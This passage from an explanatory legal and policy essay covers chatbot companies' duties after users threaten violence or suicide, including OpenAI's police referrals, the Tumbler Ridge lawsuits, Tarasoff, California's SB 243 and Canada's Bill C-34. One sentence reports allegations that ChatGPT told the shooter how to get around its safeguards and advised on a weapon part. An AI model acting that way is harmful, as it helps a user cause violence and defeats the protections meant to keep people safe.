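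The timing of the change matters too. O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI began refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which seems to mean before the shooting. The company could then have applied the looser rule to accounts it had recently banned for violence, but her letter doesn't mention any such check. (The timing may also affect the evidence. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a safety improvement to prove negligence if the defendant made it after the injury, but that protection doesn't cover earlier ones.)

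When a user is a minor, OpenAI now has an option between telling no one and telling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a minor, but in June 2025 OpenAI had no parental controls, so there was no linked parent to alert.

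### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" between July and September. That is a little over two a day, or roughly one for every five million weekly users of its models. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI didn't say which countries' authorities it contacted, how many referrals led to an arrest or how the total compares with any earlier quarter.

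Without an earlier figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much the new criteria changed the number of referrals. The total also doesn't show how many referrals were accurate. Two hundred accurate referrals would be a considerable achievement, but each mistaken one would mean an innocent person had to explain their chats to the police.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 10 in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of them. The company now seems to contact the police about danger much more often than they contact it.

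OpenAI linked to news reports about two cases as evidence that referrals disrupt violence. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, as Rijo summarizes it, involved a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to keep away from his son.

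Those dates put the start of his detention around 20 June, so his case can't be one of the 200 referrals from the third quarter. If the accusation is true, OpenAI's referral may have saved a child's life. But the man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. A threat can look different if the chatbot suggested the scenario or the user was answering its questions. A company that refers someone to the police should at least provide both sides of the conversation.

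OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report early in 2027 and every six months after that. It hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger. But the police often can't tell whether they prevented an attack or only frightened someone who was never going to attack.

### Tarasoff

The legal model for a duty to warn is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In the summer of 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist notified the campus police, who questioned Poddar, thought he seemed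 rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then stopped any further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

Under the common law, people generally have no duty to control someone else's behavior or to warn those that person might hurt. One exception is for people who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the potential victim. The court held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. If a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Lawyers still quote the court's statement of the limit on confidentiality: "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

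Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step, so "duty to warn" is a slightly misleading name for the *Tarasoff* rule, which is a duty to protect. The psychologist in the case had called the police, but the court still let the parents pursue their claim against the therapists because nobody had warned the woman in danger.

Later law narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighborhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn the neighborhood because he had not threatened an identifiable child. A 1985 California statute limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and it protected therapists who make reasonable efforts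 to tell both the victim and the police. Other states differ on whether therapists are required to act or only permitted to, and the Supreme Court of Texas declined in 1999 to adopt the *Tarasoff* duty.

### Is a chatbot company like a therapist?

The comparison between OpenAI and a therapist is weakest in the relationship each has with the people it serves. A therapist assesses a particular patient and agrees to treat them, while OpenAI offers one service to more than a billion people, many of whom only want help with homework or emails. But some users do treat ChatGPT as a therapist, as Sophie Rottenberg did. Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) quotes the lab's co-director, Ryan Calo, who wondered whether a therapist's obligation would be appropriate "to the extent that someone is substituting chat for a therapist".

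A court that took this approach would have to decide which users were in something like therapy. The company's duty would then depend on a fact it could discover only by examining their conversations. The approach would also have an odd result in violence cases, because the company would have no duty if a user planned an attack without ever discussing their feelings.

Altman has asked for conversations with AI to have the legal protection that patients' conversations have. In California, that protection comes with an exception for dangerous patients, and therapists also have the *Tarasoff* duty. OpenAI is less inconsistent than it looks in wanting a therapist's confidentiality but not a therapist's responsibility, because Altman accepted that people might review threats to life, and his company already makes referrals. It resists legal liability for the referrals it doesn't make.

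OpenAI is in some ways better placed than a therapist to know what a person said, because it can keep an exact record and search it. But its reviewers see only text, and they can't ask a follow-up question or watch the person's face. They also have to allow for fiction, dark humor and curiosity about the news. Under *Tarasoff*, courts measure a therapist's judgment by the standards of the profession, and there is no established profession of reading strangers' chats for signs that they might kill someone. OpenAI may be helping to create one. The more it relies on behavioral experts and structured criteria, the easier it is for a court to ask whether its reviewers followed them.

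The requirement of an identifiable victim is a serious obstacle for the plaintiffs. If Van Rootselaar described shootings without indicating whom she might shoot, *Thompson* suggests that even a therapist would have had no duty to warn the town. A threat against a particular school would make the plaintiffs' case much stronger, because the victims would be a limited group that the police could protect. OpenAI's current criteria allow a referral even when the user has named no target, so the company may now report people whom a therapist in California would have no legal duty to report.

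The number of users also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 users whom OpenAI bans over violence would otherwise kill someone, and that a police visit would stop half of them. Reporting all of the banned users would then mean 2,000 police visits for every killer stopped. Many people would accept that to prevent an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge, but it is a lot to accept if the police arrive armed. A therapist rarely has to think about this, because no therapist has 2,000 patients who talk about violence.

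### Do duty-to-warn laws save lives?

Justice William Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, predicted that the ruling would increase violence because dangerous patients would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (*Journal of Law and Economics*, 2014). States had adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and in different forms, so he compared the change in homicides in states that made warnings mandatory with the change over the same period in states that hadn't. He used a fixed-effects regression, which controls for permanent differences between states and for nationwide trends, and estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by 5%.

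In a state with 400 homicides a year, a 5% increase would mean 20 more deaths, a surprisingly large effect for a rule about therapists. If people who are in treatment, or would be without the law, commit 10% of homicides, their killings would have to rise by half to cause that increase, and if they commit 5%, their killings would have to double. Either is possible, but a much smaller effect would be easier to believe.

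The design has other weaknesses. There are only 50 states, and homicide rose and fell sharply in the decades after *Tarasoff*, partly because of the crack cocaine trade, which reached different places at different times. In a regression, a local rise or fall like that can look like the effect of a law. States may also have passed these laws because violence was already increasing. More recent econometric work has shown that such comparisons can be biased when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years. State totals also can't show whether patients stopped talking or whether therapists started turning away patients who frightened them.

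The study is a good reason to take the silence problem seriously, but its 5% figure is too uncertain to apply to chatbots. The threat of a referral probably also deters fewer chatbot users than therapy patients, because therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, whereas few people read a chatbot's privacy policy. A patient who leaves therapy loses a treatment that might have prevented the violence, while a would-be attacker who leaves ChatGPT may lose much less, or may even lose a source of help with the attack.

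### The lawsuits

Survivors, witnesses and victims' families are suing OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, as is the province of British Columbia. The province wants damages for costs such as mental health care and replacing the school, which it is demolishing. It also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligently failing to report what it knew, a claim that requires something like a *Tarasoff* duty. They also claim that ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar. The Canadian Press cites reports in the magazine Mother Jones that the chatbot told her how to get around its safeguards and advised her on a weapon part she had made. Lawsuits by victims and their families accuse the company of aiding and abetting her, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's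 defense.

The second kind of claim avoids much of the argument about therapists. The rule that people need not protect strangers applies to people who merely fail to help, but someone whose own conduct adds to a danger usually owes ordinary care to the people it threatens. This kind of claim also intrudes less on privacy, because a company can make its chatbot refuse to help with an attack without keeping the conversation, reading it or telling anyone about it.

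OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. It argues that no law required it to report the conversations or the crime, and it denies that a chatbot developer has the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a specific person. It also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

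Those refusals are evidence that the safeguards often worked. They also make it harder to say that nothing seemed wrong, because each time the software had identified a request it shouldn't fulfill. How strongly they suggest danger depends on what she asked for and when. A thousand refusals to write violent fiction would be weaker evidence than ten refusals to help plan a shooting.

According to IT之家, OpenAI also says that after receiving several safety messages, Van Rootselaar complained about the new version of ChatGPT and wrote that she would switch to other AI tools. Her use then fell by more than 90%. If this is right, it is a small real-world example of the silence problem. The safeguards may have denied her help with violence, but they also left OpenAI with far fewer conversations that might reveal a plan. OpenAI's new practice of ending chats that fixate on violence could have the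 same effect.

Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI also argues the cases belong in British Columbia's courts, since they involve the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Canadian law could help the company. The Supreme Court of Canada has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), it allowed, but did not require, a psychiatrist to break even lawyer-client confidentiality to prevent serious and imminent harm to an identifiable person or group.

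OpenAI's list of institutions also suggests a causation defense. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects negligence claims against chatbot companies to depend heavily on causation. In California, the plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI's failure was a substantial factor in the deaths. If OpenAI had reported the shooter in June 2025, the police would have had eight months to act, which is plenty of time to visit a home and look for guns. But they might have talked to her and left, as the Berkeley police did with Poddar.

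The court has yet to decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. But on 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the company's request to keep the chat logs secret and set their release for 8 December. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US federal law on the disclosure of electronic messages. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown the act applied to ChatGPT. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and in more than a month nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. She allowed narrow redactions, and the logs about weapons and explosives will stay secret for now.

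The order shows how little a user's privacy may count once the user is dead and the conversations are evidence. OpenAI was the only party defending that privacy, and it had its own reasons for keeping the chats out of the newspapers. It had earlier refused to give them to the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). That refusal left the company whose decision was in question in control of the best evidence about it. Refusing would be easier to defend if the conversations belonged to a living user suspected of nothing.

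A Florida lawsuit also tests the duty to warn. A woman is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. The first argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had reviewed the shooter's account.

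If courts accepted OpenAI's defense in Florida and rejected it in California, a company would face less legal risk if it never checked conversations for signs of danger. Courts could avoid this by asking what a careful company *should* have known, as *Tarasoff* does with therapists. But that standard comes close to a duty to monitor, and courts would have to decide how much of all users' conversations a careful company would read.

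### From violence to self-harm

California's courts have been reluctant to extend *Tarasoff* to suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a young woman who had died by suicide sued her psychiatrist for not warning them about her condition. A state appeals court held that a therapist's duty to warn covers violence to others, not self-inflicted harm. The court reasoned that confidentiality was too important to treatment to give up when the patient endangered only herself. *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) is even less favorable to anyone suing a chatbot company. A young man had confided in pastors before his suicide, and the California Supreme Court declined to impose a duty on counselors who were not therapists to refer him to professional help.

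OpenAI's procedures make the same distinction. The company reports threats to others to the police, but when an adult is at risk of suicide, it notifies a contact the user has chosen, if there is one. The distinction is practical as well as principled. OpenAI made about 15 police referrals a week in the third quarter of 2026, while it estimates that more than a million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A duty to report even a small fraction of them to the police would make referrals routine.

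This doesn't mean a company owes suicidal users less. In a violence case, the plaintiff has to explain why a company should protect a stranger from one of its users, but in a suicide case the person at risk is the user, so the plaintiff can rely on the ordinary care that a business owes its customers. *Bellah* itself recognized that a psychiatrist may have to take reasonable steps to prevent a patient's suicide, even without a duty to tell the parents. For a chatbot company, reasonable care might mean a better reply, a refusal to give dangerous details or a persistent effort to connect the user with a person, none of which requires telling anyone else.

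The line is hardest to apply when someone is a danger both to themselves and to others. Van Rootselaar killed herself after killing eight people. Ayanian describes a lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly with ChatGPT's encouragement. A reviewer who notices only the suicide risk in such a conversation may treat it as a private matter and not contact the police. The company can safely keep a suicidal user's confidence only after checking whether anyone else is in danger, which may require reading the conversation more closely than the suicide risk alone would justify.

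## Laws that require chatbots to respond to suicidal users

In the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases, courts have to decide after people have died what a careful company would have done. Legislatures in the United States and Canada have started to write some of the rules in advance. Their laws mainly require chatbots to respond to users who talk about suicide by pointing them to a crisis service. The effect on privacy depends on whether a law also requires the company to look for danger, store what it finds or tell anyone else.

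### California's SB 243

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. Because this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, it isn't limited to companion apps such as Character.AI. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. It probably covers ChatGPT, since many people confide in it as well as use it for work.

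The central clause bars an operator from letting its chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". (Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide.) The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express suicidal ideation or self-harm. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

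A company can't make these referrals without detecting what users express, so the law includes a limited duty to monitor. Software can do this without staff reading any conversations. The law doesn't require the company to store conversations or to tell a parent, a doctor or the police about a user.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals made in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. It must not contain identifiers or personal information about users. The first report will cover 2026, so a company that deletes its chats and didn't start counting referrals in January 2026 can't reconstruct the number.

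The number of crisis referrals will be hard to interpret because it counts notifications, not people. OpenAI says ChatGPT told Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If each of those had been a crisis referral, he would have added as much to the total as 100 people who each mentioned suicide once. The total could also rise because a company made its classifier more sensitive. An earlier draft of the California bill would have counted how often companies detected suicidal ideation and required regular third-party audits. According to the Legislature's analysis, the bill lost some support because amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and some video games. Audits would have made the numbers more trustworthy, but auditors might have wanted to see users' real conversations.

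Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law's duties add to those under other laws, so complying with it doesn't protect a company from a negligence suit like the Raines' or from any common-law duty to warn.

The extra protections for minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, apply only to users whom the operator "knows" to be minors, so operators have some reason to avoid learning users' ages.

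### New York's companion law

New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025 according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, makes the duty to monitor explicit. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), an AI companion must have a protocol to take "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal ideation or self-harm that a user expresses. When it detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as 988. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law does not define what counts as an "expression" of self-harm or, beyond the referral, which efforts are "reasonable".

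New York's law doesn't require an annual count. The state attorney general enforces it through penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

New York's law on AI companions may not cover the chatbots that offer the most privacy. In the text that AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) reproduces, a companion simulates a sustained relationship by retaining information from earlier interactions to personalize later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these three with "and", so a chatbot that erases everything when the user closes the window arguably falls outside it. Its operator may then have no duty to detect suicidal talk or make a crisis referral, even though a referral needs no stored data.

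The law also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could make a better case for excluding ChatGPT under that wording than under California's exclusion, which uses the word "only".

### The other states and "evidence-based" detection

Nearly a dozen states have recently enacted laws that require companion chatbots to detect suicidal talk and connect users to crisis resources, according to Hanson's review for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. State attorneys general usually enforce these laws, but California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington let individuals sue. Most of the laws require companies to report or publish how many referrals they make. None sets a threshold at which a chatbot must end a conversation.

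States differ on what companies must detect and how. Oregon's SB 1546 extends detection to self-harm "intent", which a classifier may have to infer from hints. Connecticut's SB 5 will require companies to respond using "clinical best practices and expertise". Several states, including California, call for "evidence-based methods". Utah's 2025 law instead restricts the sale and sharing of what users tell mental health chatbots.

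California's law requires evidence-based methods for "measuring suicidal ideation". Hanson argues that "evidence-based" is a poor legal standard because there is no accurate, widely validated way to predict suicide at scale outside a clinic. He is right about prediction, but measuring ideation is easier. Clinicians already do it with questionnaires such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which begins with whether the person has wished to be dead and then covers methods, intent and plans. A company could ask clinicians to rate a set of test conversations on that scale and then check how often its classifier agrees with them. The law doesn't specify how close the agreement has to be. It is also odd that the clause appears among the reporting rules, since the report required by the final law contains no measurement of ideation. The clause may be left over from the draft that required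 a count of detections.

Her more practical criticism is that chatbots can miss people who only hint at suicide. In pilot studies, language models responded well to explicit statements of intent but inconsistently to passive ones. When a test message mentioned wondering about death, with no method or time in mind, one model treated it as a philosophical question and gave no crisis line. Such misses also distort the public totals, because a company with a poor classifier will report fewer referrals and may appear to have fewer users at risk.

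Hanson also sees a conflict with privacy law. Washington and Connecticut restrict what companies may do with health information that they infer about people, which includes suicide risk scores. She concludes that companies must retain sensitive data to detect risk effectively. That conclusion is too strong for the basic referral. A score that exists for a second and triggers a referral to a crisis line is much easier to justify under these laws than one that a company keeps for years.

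The conflict is more serious when a company trains or tests a classifier, because it needs realistic conversations. Removing the 18 identifiers listed in the federal health privacy rules can also remove context that the classifier needs, but keeping that context makes it easier to identify the speaker. If people can withdraw consent, as under Vermont's H 814, those at greatest risk may be missing from the data. Companies can avoid some of these problems by using paid volunteers and invented conversations, though these may not sound much like a real person in distress.

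### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge attack. The bill would regulate chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, if they have enough users or the government designates them as risky.

Section 51 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) applies when a user expresses suicidal ideation, an intention to self-harm or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must "immediately interrupt" the interaction and direct the user to an appropriate crisis service that is available at that moment and lets the user interact with a human being. California and New York do not require chatbots to interrupt the interaction or to respond to threats against other people.

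Two exemptions in the bill do little to protect chatbot users' privacy, despite appearing to. Under one of them, section 12, nothing in the act requires an operator to "proactively search content" to identify harmful content. But "harmful content" covers only seven defined categories, such as child sexual abuse material and content that encourages a child to self-harm. An adult's message that she wants to die fits none of them, so the company still has to detect it to comply with section 51.

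Section 11 exempts private messaging only on social media and other online services. The act therefore covers a teenager who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, but not one who tells a friend in a private message. The difference is arguably reasonable, because the chatbot's operator supplies the other side of the conversation. Users may still be surprised that chatbot conversations have less privacy protection, since they feel more private.

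The bill requires each company to submit a "digital safety plan" to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan must disclose the company's criteria, "if any", for notifying the police that a user may kill or seriously injure another person, but the bill doesn't require companies to call the police. The plan must also give the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances. The public version must omit the circumstances, and no version may contain personal information. These disclosures would fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's announcement of more than 200 referrals, which didn't name the countries involved.

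Under section 17, the Commission must also issue guidelines on when companies *should* notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The guidelines will cover cases with "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk to another person's life or safety, but not cases where users are a danger only to themselves. The threshold is low, and unlike OpenAI's current rule, it doesn't include the word "imminent". It might well have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025.

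The Canadian government must publish a statement on how each of its bills affects the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. *Bill C-34* (2026), the Department of Justice Canada's statement tabled on 19 October, lists section 8 of the Charter among the rights the bill engages. Section 8 protects people against unreasonable searches by the state. To satisfy it, a law that authorizes a search must balance privacy against the state's interest and intrude no more than reasonably necessary.

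The duty to show users a crisis service should pass this test fairly easily, because the user's words don't have to reach the government. The police guidelines are less likely to pass. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada held that police had carried out a search when they asked an internet provider for a customer's identity and the provider voluntarily disclosed it. A chatbot company that contacts the police without being asked is different, but government guidelines on when to do so reduce the difference.

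The bill isn't law yet. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reported that the House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. By 5 December, only one day of public testimony remained, and the committee will turn to amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so the minister, Marc Miller, can largely decide which amendments pass. The bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 has been the most prominent issue, and the chatbot rules could pass with much less scrutiny.

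### A chatbot that keeps no logs

A companion chatbot could erase every conversation when the session ends. During the session, a classifier would check each message. If it detected suicidal talk, the chatbot would show a crisis line and add one to a counter. The company would keep only the yearly total.

| Requirement | Does the chatbot comply? |
|---|---|
| SB 243: prevent suicide and self-harm content | Yes, if its safeguards work within the session |
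| SB 243: refer users who express suicidal thoughts | Yes, except when the classifier misses them |
| SB 243: publish the protocol | Yes, nothing in it depends on user data |
| SB 243: report an annual count without identifiers | Yes |
| SB 243: use evidence-based methods | Probably, if the company tested the classifier before release |
| C-34: interrupt and direct the user to a live human service | Not if the crisis line only appears beside a continuing chat |
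| C-34: respond to threats against others | No, because it detects only suicidal talk |
| C-34: let users flag failures | Yes, if the company adds a reporting tool |
| C-34: keep records that show compliance | Unclear |
| C-34: disclose any criteria for notifying police | Yes, by stating that it has none |

The design fares well under California law. It might even fall outside SB 243, if a chatbot with no memory can't "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". But a company would be unwise to rely on that, because someone can return to the same character every evening and feel attached to it even if the software starts afresh each time.

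The main weakness of California's law is that compliance is hard to prove in individual cases. If a family claims that the chatbot never showed their son a crisis line, the company can show that its classifier passed its tests and that it counted, say, 40,000 crisis referrals that year, but not that their son received one. The family would have to prove the violation, which might also be difficult without a transcript from his phone. The company could reduce this problem by storing a dated receipt for each referral on the user's device, though a person who shares a phone with a parent might not want one there.

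The company also can't check how the classifier performs on real conversations after release. It could ask some users to donate their conversations, but people who agree may write differently from those who don't.

Two of the failures under C-34 are easy to fix. The company could pause the chat when it shows the crisis line, and train a second classifier to detect threats to other people so that it can refer users who make them to a suitable service. The reporting tool is also manageable because users who flag a bad response could choose to attach the conversation.

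The hardest requirement to meet without keeping logs is section 25, which requires an operator to keep all records "necessary to determine whether the operator is complying with its duties", subject to regulations that don't exist yet. The counter, test results and old versions of the classifier might be enough. But a regulator could reasonably say that it needs to see some conversations to tell whether the chatbot interrupted the right ones, and companies would then have to keep some logs. Other provisions suggest that the drafters didn't intend this. The Commission must take privacy rights into account when it makes rules, and the inventory of data that companies must provide excludes the content of chats. An amendment stating that section 25 doesn't require companies to keep conversations would remove the doubt.

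Companies may keep more information than the law requires. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises businesses that deploy another company's chatbot in California to secure "the ability to monitor and report interactions" in their contracts. SB 243 requires them to report only a total, but lawyers often recommend collecting more so that clients can defend themselves.

### Blunt referrals

A company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to show the crisis line too often. Take again 1,000,000 weekly users, of whom 1,500 show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the company makes its classifier more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of them instead of 90%, but its specificity falls from 99% to 90%. The chatbot now refers 135 more people who show the signs. It also refers 99,850 people who don't, ten times as many as before. Under SB 243, a missed referral that leads to an injury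 can cost $1,000 or more, while an unnecessary one costs nothing. (The published totals may pull slightly the other way, since no company wants a headline about having the most suicidal users.)

Showing a crisis line number more often than necessary does little harm if the conversation continues. The greater risk is that the chatbot stops talking about suicide, and SB 243's wording encourages this. An earlier version, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, called for a protocol for "addressing" a user's suicidal thoughts. The final law calls for one that prevents suicide "content", and companies must report on their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". A cautious lawyer could conclude that the chatbot should give the number and change the subject. Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts for the first time could feel rejected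 by that. If talking to a chatbot in itself prevents some suicides, the user also loses that benefit, even though the disclosure has stayed private.

Courts can avoid this reading. The law requires the chatbot to refer people to a suicide hotline, so it can't sensibly ban every mention of suicide. "Content" more plausibly means encouragement or instructions. A company can also have its chatbot show the crisis line and continue the conversation. Abruptly brushing a user off might itself count as negligence, so lawyers have reason to worry about responses that are too cold as well as too permissive.

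Canada's bill is less flexible. Most of its duties on chatbot operators call for measures "adequate to mitigate the risk" of some harm, but section 51 requires measures that *cause* an immediate interruption of the conversation. The social media rules include a clause against disproportionate limits on users' expression, and the chatbot rules have no equivalent. The Commission could impose penalties of up to 3% of a company's global revenue or 10 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater. Fines for offenses, such as disobeying the Commission's orders, could reach 5% or 20 million dollars, whichever is greater. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) notes that companies will have a due diligence defense, so a company that took proper care shouldn't be fined every time its chatbot fails to detect a user in danger. The bill also requires operators to interrupt the conversation but not to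 end it. Both laws would be better if they said explicitly that the chatbot may resume a supportive conversation after the referral.

### Over-reporting to the police

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group campaigning against the bill, argues in an Epoch Times opinion article that its chatbot rules will lead companies to send the police large numbers of innocent conversations. He points to the large penalties, the vague duties and the requirement to disclose criteria for police reports, which companies may take as encouragement to report more users. He also suggests that the "crisis intervention services" in section 51 could include the police.

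The last point misreads the bill. Section 51 directs the *user* to a service and doesn't send the conversation anywhere. The bill also doesn't penalize a company for failing to call the police. A company with no criteria can comply by saying so in its plan.

Neilson's argument about incentives is stronger, though the pressure to report users is more likely to come from lawsuits than from the safety plans. Once the Commission issues its guidelines, a plaintiff in a case like Tumbler Ridge could argue that a careful company would have followed them. A company that reports too many people faces a smaller risk, because people rarely sue after the police question them and leave them alone. The plans would make over-reporting somewhat more visible, since each company has to disclose how many notifications it made, though not how many turned out to be justified.

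### Danger that builds over several sessions

SB 243 covers chatbots because they can form a relationship with a user over time, but the crisis referral it requires depends on what the user expresses at a given moment. Someone who reveals a little more each week may never write a message that triggers the referral. In OpenAI's tests, notes about earlier warning signs substantially improved ChatGPT's responses, but SB 243 does not require companies to keep such notes.

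Repeated referrals can also satisfy the law without helping. SB 243 doesn't require the response to change after the tenth referral, or the hundredth.

This is a serious limitation, but a general duty to track users' mental health would greatly reduce their privacy. Every companion chatbot company would have to keep records on the people who confide in its chatbot, including the many who are never in danger, and a court could later order the company to hand those records over. A narrower rule could apply only to companies that already store information about their users between conversations. If a company stores someone's birthday and favorite songs to make its chatbot more engaging, privacy is a weak reason for discarding the fact that they talked about suicide last week.

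## Willful blindness: when avoiding knowledge counts as knowledge

Some legal duties apply only to people who know a particular fact, which gives a company a reason not to find out. The doctrine of willful blindness limits this strategy by treating people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The legal test is much narrower than the phrase suggests, and a company doesn't meet it just because it can't see what its users write.

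### A smuggler and a deep fryer

The leading American criminal case is *U.S. v. Jewell* (Browning, 1976). Charles Jewell drove into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the back seat. He testified that he didn't know the marijuana was there. The jury also heard evidence that he knew about the compartment and had good reason to suspect what was in it, but avoided checking so that he could deny responsibility if the drugs were found. The judge told the jurors they could convict him if his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid the truth.

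The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld this instruction. Browning wrote for the majority that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things without being absolutely certain of them. Four of the 13 judges dissented, including Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court.

The modern test comes from a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It used a model sold overseas, which had no U.S. patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it was a copy, and he missed SEB's patent. The law on inducing others to infringe a patent requires knowledge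 of the infringement. By eight votes to one, the Court held that willful blindness was enough if the defendant

1. subjectively believed that there was a high probability that a fact existed, and
2. took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, this was the first time the Court held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge. The Court rejected a looser test, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", because a defendant could meet it without believing that the fact was highly probable or actively avoiding the truth.

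The table compares willful blindness with other states of mind, using a chatbot user who is planning suicide.

| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Being aware of the fact | A reviewer reads the user's plan |
| Willful blindness | Believing the fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation | A manager believes this user is planning suicide and closes the case unread so that the company can deny knowing |
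| Recklessness | Knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk | Managers know the chatbot often encourages suicidal users and release it anyway |
| Negligence | Failing to recognize a risk that one should have recognized | Nobody thinks to test the chatbot on suicidal messages |
| Constructive knowledge | Having reason to know, whatever one actually believed | The plan is in a complaint that staff should have opened but overlooked |

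The Ninth Circuit's *Deliberate Ignorance*, a model jury instruction based on *Jewell*, excludes defendants who were "simply negligent, careless, or foolish" and those who actually believed the fact was false. A reviewer who sincerely mistakes a suicide plan for fiction therefore isn't willfully blind, even if the mistake was careless.

### Some users and this user

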